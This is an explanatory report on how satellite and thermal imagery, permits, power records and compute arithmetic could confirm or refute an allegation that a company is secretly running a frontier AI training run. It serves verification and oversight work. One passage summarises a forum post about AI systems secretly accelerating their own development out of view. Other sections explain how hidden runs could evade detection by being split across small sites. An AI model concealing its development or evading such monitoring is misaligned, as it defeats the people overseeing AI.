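# Physical and commercial evidence for an undisclosed frontier AI training run

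## What a large training run consumes, and what would have to be shown

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and training is the computation that sets them. In pre-training, the computer feeds the model text or images, measures how badly it predicts the next piece, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A training run is any sustained computation of either kind that creates a model or substantially improves one. The largest runs, called frontier runs, use tens of thousands of specialised chips for months.

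Companies seldom announce a training run while it is under way, and they might want to hide one from competitors or a government. Suppose an employee says their company is hiding a run, and the company denies it or says nothing. Chips, buildings and electricity are hard to conceal, so outsiders might look for confirmation in satellite images, building permits, power records, chip deliveries, cloud contracts, company accounts and job advertisements. How well any of these could confirm or refute the claim depends on how much a run consumes and exactly what the employee alleged.

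### The units

Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, it performs. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Many chips running for a short time can reach the same total as fewer chips running for longer.

Inference is the other main use of the same hardware. It means running a finished model to answer requests from customers or from people and programs inside the company.

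Data centers hold chips of several makes and ages, so analysts convert their capacity to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI hardware and training, divides a site's peak speed by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the H100's rated maximum when it stores each number in 8 bits. Storing numbers in 16 bits is more precise but about half as fast. As far as Epoch knows, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, though developers do not always disclose this.

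IT power is the electricity that servers and network equipment draw. Facility power adds cooling and other building loads, and the ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Where it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a PUE at peak load of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. At these ratios, comparing the IT power estimated from a chip count with a figure for the whole building introduces an error of 20 to 40%.

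### From FLOP to chips and megawatts

The largest training run with a public compute estimate produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (5e26). *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a RAND Forecasting Initiative question that opened that September, cites the same estimate. A year later, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run.

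Someone may have trained a larger model. Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a pace that would put the largest run of mid-2026 near 2.5e27 FLOP. Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, and Epoch AI counts only publicly announced models, so its lists would not include a secret run.

The number of chips that a run needs follows from four quantities:

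$$N = \frac{C}{T \times u \times s}$$

Here *C* is the total FLOP, *T* the duration in seconds, *s* the peak speed of one chip and *u* the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. (They lose the rest waiting for data from memory or from each other, and to hardware failures.) For 5e26 FLOP, 100 days, 35% utilisation and the H100's 8-bit speed, this gives

$$N = \frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{8.64 \times 10^{6} \times 0.35 \times 1.979 \times 10^{15}} \approx 84{,}000$$

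The duration and utilisation are assumptions, and reasonable people choose differently. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, also assumed 100 days but set utilisation at 40%, which would lower the estimate to 73,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI separately estimated that Grok 4 required 246 million H100-hours. Spread over 100 days, that is about 102,500 chips working at 29% of their 8-bit peak. The estimates agree fairly well, but Epoch AI warns that its inputs come largely from xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

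Numerical precision matters more than any of this. If the company trained in 16-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the run would need 167,000 H100-equivalents. An outsider who does not know the precision therefore has a factor-of-two uncertainty in every later step.

The power that a given number of chips needs depends on their type. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows 1,453 watts of IT power for each H100, of which 1,275 watts is the chip's share of its server and the rest is network and other equipment. The newer GB200 takes 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s. The table applies these figures, and those for Amazon's Trainium2 and a mixture of Nvidia generations, to the run above and to one ten times larger.

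| Chips used | H100-equivalents per MW of IT power | Run of 5e26 FLOP | Run of 5e27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 only | 1,210 | 69 MW | 690 MW |
| Nvidia mixture, end of 2025 | 945 | 88 MW | 880 MW |
| Trainium2 only | 754 | 111 MW | 1,110 MW |
| H100 only | 688 | 121 MW | 1,210 MW |

*IT power for a 100-day run at 8-bit precision and 35% utilisation. 16-bit precision doubles every figure in the last two columns.*

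For a developer with a mixed and fairly recent fleet, a reasonable estimate for the smaller run is 75 to 100 MW of equipment capacity, or roughly 90 to 140 MW of facility capacity. Average draw during training is typically about three quarters of the peak, according to Epoch AI, so a meter on 88 MW of equipment would show an average of about 66 MW.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, estimates current IT power at 1,037 MW for the New Carlisle campus that Amazon built for Anthropic and 946 MW for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Epoch AI infers such figures mainly from visible cooling equipment or chip counts, and expects them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A run the size of Grok 4's would use about a tenth of the IT power at either site.

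The run would also fit in a building that nobody tracks. The ranking covers sites that will reach roughly 100 MW of IT power when complete, at least in the United States, and the institute says that smaller ones are harder to find. A company could make the run even harder to detect by spreading the same 5e26 FLOP over 300 days, which would need only 28,000 H100-equivalents and about 30 MW.

The run of 5e27 FLOP needs about 835,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. Epoch AI, in a table of sites by computing power, projected 820,000 for New Carlisle from June 2026 and 1.1 million for Colossus 2 from July, so the run would fill the first and take about three quarters of the second. New Carlisle has more power but less computing capacity because it has relied on Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than Nvidia's latest. At 16-bit precision, neither site would be enough. A run of this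 size is plausible, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that on current trends the largest run of late 2027 could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

The size of the alleged run determines how much computing capacity a company would have to commit. A run of 5e27 FLOP would take up one of the largest sites in the world, or several smaller ones linked together, for three months, while a run of 5e26 FLOP would need only a small part of a large site.

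### Six claims in one allegation

The statement "The company is secretly training a large model" combines six claims, and good evidence for one may not make the next any more likely.

1. **The capacity exists.** Somewhere there are enough working chips, with enough power, for a run of the alleged size.
2. **This company controls it.** Owner and user are often different firms. Epoch AI lists Colossus 1 as the property of SpaceXAI with Anthropic as its user, and for some sites the institute names no user at all.
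3. **It is running.** A finished building may be waiting for chips, and installed chips may be waiting for power. Epoch AI cautions that its ranking shows what sites can draw, which may be more than they do draw.
4. **It is running training.** The same buildings can serve customers. Epoch AI builds this into its definition of an AI data center, a place that developers may use "to experiment on, train, and deploy AI models".
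5. **The run is large.** A busy site may hold many modest runs. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the biggest site of December 2025 could complete that many every month.
6. **The run is undisclosed.** Companies normally train first and announce afterwards, so almost every run is undisclosed for a while. The claim has force only against something that the company has said or owes: a denial, say, or a promise to pause, or a report to a regulator that left the run out.

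The allegation is true only if all six claims are true. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the allegation has about a 53% chance (0.9⁶).

In real cases, what is most in doubt depends on the company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which the institute converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If an OpenAI employee alleged a secret run of 5e26 FLOP, it would already be clear without satellite images that the capacity existed, that OpenAI controlled it and that it was running. The only uncertainty would be what the machines were doing. For a small company with no known data center or large cloud contract, the main doubt would be whether it had the capacity, and proof that it had acquired 84,000 H100-equivalents would be startling in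 itself.

### Unknown sites and undisclosed use

A company can hide a training run at an unknown site (a data center that outsiders have not found or have not recognised as an AI facility) or inside a publicly known data center (undisclosed use).

Most detection research is about finding unknown sites. Much of it comes from work on treaties and addresses the risk that a government might sign an agreement to limit AI and then build a cluster in secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes looking for such clusters through inspections, data center suppliers' records, and satellite or aerial images, including infrared. It also borrows a practice from nuclear safeguards, checking a building's design so that a declared data center cannot contain a hidden room of undeclared chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds human sources,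 such as whistleblowers, and analysis of power grids, since 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. It also notes that military reactors already produce power on that scale, so a determined state might keep its cluster off the grid.

Nearly all of these methods are for finding a building and are of little use once its location is known. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) is an exception. It examines whether a power meter outside the chips could distinguish training from inference, but it uses simulated power traces because real ones were unavailable.

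An employee of a leading developer will usually be alleging undisclosed use of existing computing capacity, because such a company does not need a secret building. The run of 84,000 H100-equivalents is about 5% of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025, and about 14% of that of SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers that Epoch AI covers. The 90% interval for OpenAI's capacity is 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, and a secret run of this size would be less than a fifth of the distance from the central estimate to either end.

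*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post about AI systems that might secretly speed up their own development, reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. The author, who thinks such secrecy somewhat unlikely but worrying, argues that most of the construction would happen beforehand and that data centers serving weak models to the public look much like those running powerful agents internally. The author also doubts that anyone could expose the secret by adding up the company's public services and noticing that it has far more inference capacity than those services could use. Outsiders would have to know how much computing each model needs and how heavily customers use it, and the company could serve small models that need little computing while keeping most of its hardware for itself.

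The same post predicts that the public would dismiss an employee's unsupported statement as hype. A commenter replied that a whistleblower would need to bring proof, such as logs or a lot of internal correspondence. That seems right for undisclosed use, but if the alleged secret is a building, an address might be enough, since outsiders could go and look.

### Where a run begins and ends

The arithmetic above treats a run as one computation with a start date and an end date. Inside a company, a run's boundaries are less clear, so an accuser and a spokesman could honestly describe the same machines differently.

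Heavy use of chips and electricity does not prove that a company has done a large training run, and experiments are one reason. Before a company commits to an expensive run, it trains many smaller models to find out which methods work. Sholto Douglas, who researches reinforcement learning at Anthropic, calls these tests essential in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Twenty-five experiments of 2e25 FLOP, each about the size of GPT-4's training, add up to 5e26 FLOP. They would keep the chips as busy as a single run of that size, with much the same electricity bill.

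Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The model has to generate answers before they can be scored, and this is the same operation used to serve customers. A cluster in the middle of such a run may therefore spend much of its time on inference.

Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP does not count later versions and fine-tunes of the same base model separately. Under that rule, a company could improve one base model in instalments for a year, use more FLOP than it took to train Grok 4, and truthfully say that it had not begun training a new model. The definition used here counts any instalment that substantially improves the model as a training run, though people could disagree about which improvements are substantial.

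A company may run a lot of internal inference on an unreleased model, either for its own engineers or to write text and solve problems that later become training data for the model's successor. An employee who sees a huge internal workload under an unfamiliar model name might honestly mistake it for a training run.

To avoid some of this confusion, the employee should say, before anyone looks for evidence, roughly how many chips are involved and since when, whether they are running one connected job, and whether that job is changing a model's parameters. An allegation without those details is hard to confirm or refute.

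### How much an observation is worth

Most of what outsiders can see fits a secret run and also fits a company that is merely growing. The likelihood ratio puts a number on the difference. It is the probability of the observation if the allegation is true, divided by its probability if the allegation is false. To update a belief, express it as odds and multiply by the ratio. With invented figures, and a starting belief of 10% (odds of 1 to 9):

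- A known campus runs near full power: 90% likely if the allegation is true, 85% if false. The ratio is 1.06, and belief rises from 10% to 10.5%.
- An authentic internal log of the run comes to light: 20% likely if true, 0.4% if false. The ratio is 50, and belief rises from 10% to 85%.

The first observation is very weak evidence that the employee is right, because it is almost as likely if the employee is wrong. It feels like confirmation because it is nearly certain if the employee is right.

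The ratio depends on the claim being tested. A photograph of new cooling equipment may be strong evidence that capacity exists, but still have a ratio close to 1 for the allegation as a whole if nobody doubted the capacity. For a yes-or-no test, the ratio after a "yes" is the share of real runs the test detects divided by its false-alarm rate, the share of cases without a run in which it reports one. A test that detects 90% of runs and has a 30% false-alarm rate has a ratio of 3, which is enough to raise a 10% estimated probability of a run to 25%.

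Likelihood ratios from separate observations can be multiplied only if the observations are independent of each other, both assuming the allegation is true and assuming it is false. A satellite image, an air permit and a utility filing that all show the same 100 MW building are nearly one observation, and multiplying their three ratios would count the building three times.

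## Satellite, aerial and thermal images

Overhead images are mainly evidence that the capacity for an alleged run exists, which is only one of the six claims. The chips are indoors, but the equipment that cools them usually stands on the roof or beside the walls. Nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, so an analyst who can identify and measure the cooling equipment can estimate how much power the building can use and, more roughly, how many chips it could hold.

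Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute uses satellite images for its database of large AI data centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains in more detail how to interpret the images. Its author, a trained image analyst, also worked on the Epoch AI database, so the two accounts are not independent tests of the method.

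### From an address to a number of chips

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, and then uses satellite images to find the exact location. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched the county in Google Earth and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data center that the researchers had already identified in Indiana. They find some sites by accident, as when they came across new Amazon and Microsoft data centers while looking for a Meta site in an Ohio business park.

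Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

- Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or around the building.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, are narrower boxes in a regular row, without fans.
- A substation, where power arrives from the grid, is typically a grey slab covered with electrical equipment and cables.

The Federation of American Scientists advises that a building of the right size for a data center is probably a warehouse if it has only trucks and loading bays around it. It also warns that the features of data centers vary. Substations in hot countries may be indoors, and a substation beside a data center may serve a different customer.

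The European Sentinel-2 satellites supply free images in which each pixel is 10 metres across, enough to see land clearing and new roofs. Analysts need pixels of 50 centimetres or less to recognise most of the equipment, and 30 centimetres or less to count the small fans on some cooling units.

The fans matter because Epoch AI estimates cooling capacity from them. Its researchers collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. They use separate models for cooling towers, which evaporate water and have a few large fans, and air-cooled chillers, which have many small ones. The IT power is then:

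$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from lighting and power supplies rather than from the servers. Multiplying the IT power by the peak PUE gives the facility power.

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and from these the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document puts the nominal capacity at 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons a minute correspond to one cooling ton, which for a tower is 4,396 watts of heat:

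$$\frac{144{,}480}{3} \times 4{,}396 \text{ W} \approx 211.7 \text{ MW}$$

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but they are for heat removal, and the IT power must be somewhat lower. The IT power would be between 175 and 210 MW with Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, assuming Google installed no spare cooling.

The last step, from power to chips, is usually less certain. Epoch AI seldom knows which chips a building contains, so it infers them from estimates of what the company owned about three months before the building opened. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a page updated in September 2026, lists four types of Google's own chips and estimates that the whole campus has 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 840 per megawatt. At that ratio, the building with the seven towers could hold 147,000 to 177,000 H100-equivalents. The 100-day run of 5e26 FLOP needs 84,000,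 about half of them. The page lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative.

### How far to trust the estimates

Epoch AI reports near-perfect results in the two cases where it learned a site's true cooling capacity. Where it had only another estimate to compare with, such as one based on a chip count, the model gave between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI had adjusted the model partly to fit the same reference data, so these results make it look more accurate than it would be on new sites. Based on manufacturers' specifications, a unit's true capacity could be as much as twice or as little as half the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. The margin mentioned earlier, a factor of 1.4 in about 80% of cases, seems a reasonable middle estimate.

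The error is larger for a count of chips. Suppose the model gives 100 MW of IT power for a building whose chips are unknown. Allowing for the factor of 1.4, the true figure is probably between 71 and 140 MW. The building would have 49,000 H100-equivalents at 71 MW if it contained only H100s, and 169,000 at 140 MW if it contained only GB200s. An analyst could say with some confidence that such a building might hold a run the size of Grok 4's, but not whether it had room for two.

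Other evidence can narrow the range. Epoch AI has six estimates of facility power for the buildings at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, from sources that include the cooling equipment and direct reports of capacity. The estimates run from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the cooling equipment alone gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW for Colossus 1, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. Images of the substations there gave a better estimate. The local utility had said that one substation would supply 150 MW, and a later one looked about the same size. The utility's announcements gave 142 MW for the first and 150 MW for the second.

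The worst error that Epoch AI describes came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, its researchers mistook the cooling units for evaporative towers, and the model's estimate was 1.5 GW. The units were air-cooled condensers, which look similar from above but remove much less heat for the same fan area. The mistake was easy to catch because 1.5 GW is unrealistic for a building of that size, but a similar mistake that doubled the estimate for a medium-sized building might go unnoticed.

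Some buildings have no visible cooling equipment to count. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI leaves this design out of its cooling model, though it expects the design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. The method may therefore be unable to test an allegation about Amazon or a developer that rents from it.

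In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing, argued that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. The Omaha result partly answers this by showing that an image can give a good estimate of the most power a building could use. Heim and Pilz still seem right about chip type and actual power use. The federation calls the figures approximations of capacity, not measurements of energy use.

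Images are more reliable about dates, and providers keep archives, so an analyst can check an allegation about last year. In October 2024 Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100 MW site in Ajman that would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found an image from 3 April in which the builders had not finished laying the foundations, and in August the steel was only nearing completion. The federation concedes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". If an employee had alleged a training run in that building in the summer of 2025, a free image would have refuted it.

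A large data center usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so a new building for a secret run would be visible as a construction site for a long time before the run, but only somebody looking at the right place would notice it.

### Searching for unknown sites

As of 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45% of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30 to 78%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites, has most of its coverage in the United States, and generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It also says that some sites are too obscure for it to find any news or rumours of them, and that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

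With coverage this low, failing to find a suspicious site is weak evidence that there isn't one. If a hidden site had the same 45% chance of appearing in the database as the average chip, its absence would have a likelihood ratio of 0.55, which would lower a 10% probability that the site exists to about 6%. A company trying to avoid attention would presumably have a site with a lower chance of appearing, so the ratio would be even closer to 1.

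A more thorough search would have to cover the ground systematically. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that this is feasible even for the largest data centers, because their buildings may be too generic to recognise unless the searcher knows where to look. Commercial images also cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars a square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, photographing the contiguous United States once would cost more than $100 million, so a searcher would have to start with free, coarse images and buy better ones only for promising places.

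Software could do some of the searching. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier that judges whether a building in a satellite image is a data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the classifier recognised every data center above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Based on these results, Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10 MW as roughly the size below which satellite detection starts to fail. They acknowledge that the evidence for this figure is thin because it comes from a single analysis. If the program missed every site below 10 MW, and the largest it missed was 3.2 MW, then the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the true limit could be anywhere in that range. They also do not say how many larger sites the sample contained, and a perfect score is weaker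 evidence if there were only a few. A program that detects only 75% of data centers would still have about a 6% chance of recognising ten out of ten.

They also give no false-alarm rate, which matters at least as much as the detection rate in a search. As a hypothetical example, if a program examined 100,000 large buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, somebody would have to investigate 1,000 false alarms to find a single hidden site. Most of the data centers it correctly identified would be irrelevant too. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data center electricity went to work other than AI. The federation's report describes automated detection as still mostly a concept.

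### How size affects detection

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory asked how small a facility would have to be for cheaters to hide it, making an international agreement on AI unenforceable. Their argument about satellites depends on which kind of cooling is economical at each facility size.

A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents produces about 10 MW of heat. At that size operators use cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants, which are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. The chips could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In a survey of American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones did, so a row of towers beside a small building would be unusual.

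A facility of 1,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 MW, usually has an air-cooled chiller, a type also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A facility of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look much like the air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings.

The contrast between the two larger sizes is less sharp than it sounds. According to the same survey, only 3% of commercial buildings have central chillers, the same share that made a cooling tower on a small building seem anomalous. That is still a very large number of buildings in a country with millions of them. The 10 MW facility stands out because it has a whole array of towers beside a small building. This claim is plausible, but it rests on engineering judgement because the survey did not count arrays.

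In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) gave their view of how easily governments with intelligence agencies could find facilities of these four sizes. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. The table lists their judgements with the cooling equipment, and adds the time each facility would need for a run of 5e26 FLOP at the 8-bit precision and 35% utilisation assumed earlier.

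| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling | View of Scher and colleagues | Time for 5e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large arrays | Hard to hide above this size | 84 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled plant | Governments could probably locate it | 2.3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Unclear | 23 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Difficult to find below this size | 229 years |

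Koopmanschap and Barten reach similar conclusions, but they built their framework on the MIRI proposal, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent analysis would be. However, they think that even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out if its operator is deliberately concealing it, although the largest would be difficult to hide.

The run times in the last column make a hidden frontier run in a single building less of a concern. A facility small enough to pass for a supermarket would take decades to match Grok 4's training, too long for the result to be useful. Even with 10,000 H100-equivalents, the run would take more than two years. These times will shorten as chips do more computation per watt each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an efficiency improvement of a factor of 1.6 a year. At that rate,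 a 10 MW building could hold about 40,000 H100-equivalents after three years and finish the same run in seven months.

### Finding buildings or tracking chips

A company could also divide the run among several small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that governments track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers, mainly because a run can be divided this way. In its example, 100,000 H100s are split among 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each. Each site would need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and hundreds of existing data centers have more than that. Spreading the work makes training less efficient because the chips have to exchange results over longer distances. But if this raised the cost by something like 30%, a government determined to cheat would still pay it.

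By 2024, Google had already trained versions of its Gemini model across more than one data center, using, by public estimates, 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips. But it used its own fast network, which is easier than linking rented buildings over ordinary connections.

Aaron Scher was the first author of both this report and the later MIRI proposal. The two positions are compatible because a big site is hard to hide, but a run can be split across smaller ones. The run of 84,000 H100-equivalents would fit in 17 sites of 5,000 each, or 22 if it needed 30% more chips. At 6 MW each, the sites would fall between 3.2 and 10 MW, a range in which Clymer's sample had no data centers, so his results don't show whether satellites would find them.

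How much this matters depends on who is hiding the run and from whom. Scher and his co-author Lisa Thiergart were worried about governments with large budgets and secret services, and they say that looking for data centers may be enough in less hostile settings, such as a country regulating its own companies. A company hiding a run from its competitors would have to equip, connect and staff about 20 buildings, and many more people would learn of it than if it used a single campus. It would be simpler to use part of a publicly known campus. Outsiders such as journalists largely have to rely on looking for data centers, because they cannot require chip makers to report where each chip goes, as governments could.

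According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, images from above will probably be most useful together with inspections of suspect sites, and they are less useful when training is spread over many small clusters. The paper suggests that whistleblower programmes would still work in that case.

An address from an employee removes the need to search. Suppose the address leads to an anonymous building on an industrial estate that no database lists, and an image shows 100 MW of cooling equipment there. The employee could hardly have guessed this, so the image is very strong evidence that the building exists and that the employee knows something about it. It is much weaker evidence for the allegation as a whole, because an employee could also know the address of an ordinary data center that the company had not announced. If, for illustration, the image would be 80% likely when the allegation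 is true and 20% likely when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 4, and a prior probability of 10% rises to about 31%.

An image of a data center would not show whose chips were inside. Epoch AI earlier described the rental arrangement for any given data center as "sometimes secret", in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI's documentation now describes it as "often secret".

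### Whether the site is running

Most satellite images do not reliably show whether a finished building is in use. A still picture does not show whether a fan is turning, or how fast. Cars in the car park show that people are probably there, but the Federation of American Scientists does not regard them as a significant sign of activity, and they could belong to builders or electricians. At Colossus 1, a lot beside the building contained what looked like construction materials after the site had begun operating.

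Aircraft and drones get closer than satellites and can photograph the sides of equipment as well as the top. Video can also show fans turning, which means that something inside is producing heat. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to decide when a data center has started up. In the best-known aerial result so far, photographs from a plane in the spring of 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus 1, when, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the company had permission for 15. After public complaints xAI removed some, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The turbines were evidence of how much power the company could generate at the site, though a photograph of a turbine does not prove that it is running.

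Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. Their images come closest to showing whether the equipment is on, because a data center under load has to release heat. On 9 March 2026 SynMax, a company that sells monitoring of industrial sites, flew a thermal drone over a new data center called Vineland. One 50 MW building there had a reported start date of October 2025. Its rooftop cooling units were all in place, but they were uniformly cold in the thermal image. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* concludes that the building was not yet operating, five months after the reported date.

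SynMax was advertising its own service, but the inference is sound within limits. A building with tens of megawatts of working servers could not have had cold cooling units, so the image is close to proof that no large run was under way there that day. Warm units would have been much weaker evidence of a large run, because they would have shown only that the building was in use, as nearly every finished data center is.

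Satellites are beginning to do the same. SatVu, a British company, launched its second thermal satellite, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026, with pixels of up to 3.5 metres. That is smaller than one of the fans at Omaha, so the images might show which cooling towers are hot. The Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal images of data centers as a subject for future research. One example that SatVu has publicised, covered by DataCentreNews UK, shows a bitcoin mine in Texas. The camera records only heat, which the chips in a bitcoin mine also produce. SatVu hopes that a future group of satellites could pass over the same place up to 20 times a day, which might let analysts roughly follow changes in a building's power load over the day.

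### Visible signs of training

None of this shows whether the chips are used for training or inference, since they need the same cooling for both. But a company that designed a building only for training might make different choices, some of which would be visible.

Backup power is the most promising candidate. A training program saves its progress at intervals, so it can resume after a power cut with the loss of some hours of work, whereas a service for customers stops until power returns. A company planning to use a site only for training could therefore save money by buying fewer generators. Epoch AI has found that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than a site's peak power, and increasingly so at the largest AI data centers.

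The institute does not attribute this to training, however, and there are other explanations. Generators may be slow to arrive or difficult to license, or the site may have its own gas turbines or large batteries. A company with several data centers can also send customers' requests elsewhere during a power cut, so inference doesn't need full backup either. There seem to be no published counts of how often training and inference sites have low backup. If 60% of sites used mainly for training had low backup, compared with 40% of other sites, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, which would raise the probability that a site was mainly for training from 10% to 14%. The real ratio could easily be lower, because generators reflect what the company intended when it designed the site, perhaps two years before the alleged run.

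Location is also a weak clue to whether a data centre is used for training or for serving customers. Training can take place far from any city, and short connections do help a service for customers, but they save only a few hundredths of a second, which hardly matters when a model takes several seconds to write an answer. Companies choose remote sites for cheap land and available power, whatever they plan to do there.

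Links between buildings would be a better sign of a training run if outsiders could see them. Two buildings with an exceptionally fast connection are more likely to be training together, because chips working on one training run have to exchange large amounts of data continually, while a group of chips answering customers can work largely independently of other groups. But the cables are usually underground, and Epoch AI, which groups buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data center, says that they "may or may not be networked together". A construction photograph might show an open trench between two buildings, but it would not show how many fibres the company laid there, and large companies also connect their buildings for ordinary reasons.

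## Building permits, utility filings and electricity totals

A company building a data center needs permission from local authorities and, usually, power from a utility. The paperwork can include details that an image cannot show, such as who applied, how many buildings are planned and how much electricity they will need. Some of it is available years before the data center is built. But officials ask about pollution, water and wiring, and have little reason to ask whether the computers will train a model.

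### What each record contains

| Record | Typical contents | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Tax agreement | Developer, location, promised investment | Before or early in construction |
| Grid-connection request | Megawatts wanted, location, target date | Often years before the power flows |
| Building and water permits | Floor plans, number of buildings, cooling equipment | Before each stage of construction |
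| Air permit | Number and size of generators and turbines | Normally before installation |
| Utility-commission filing | New power plants and lines, their cost, who pays | When the utility seeks approval |
| Consumption record | Electricity used per hour, month or year | Afterwards, and often only inside the utility |

Air permits are usually the best of these records for estimating a data center's size. According to Epoch AI, data centers normally need one because their backup diesel generators pollute the air. A hypothetical permit for 50 generators of 3 MW each would suggest a peak load of about 150 MW. The true peak could be lower if some generators are spares, or much higher if the company backs up only part of the load. The application may also include blueprints, a street address and the owner's name.

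Developers have to request grid power early. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) notes that a large campus can be ready in about two years, but the substations and transmission lines it needs can take five to ten. Grid operators sometimes publish summaries of expected demand, and Epoch AI has used one from MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States.

State utility commissions approve a utility's prices and large investments. Data centers appear in their files because other customers may end up paying for the equipment that supplies them. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) describes such a dispute in Louisiana, where officials of the utility Entergy have backed away from promises that customers would not pay for the power infrastructure of one very large project. These filings can reveal a project's scale even when the utility keeps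 the customer's name or exact load confidential.

All of these records except the consumption record describe plans, which can change. For example, Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, so permits for that phase would have suggested more capacity than existed. A missing permit is not strong evidence that nothing was built, because local governments differ in what they put online.

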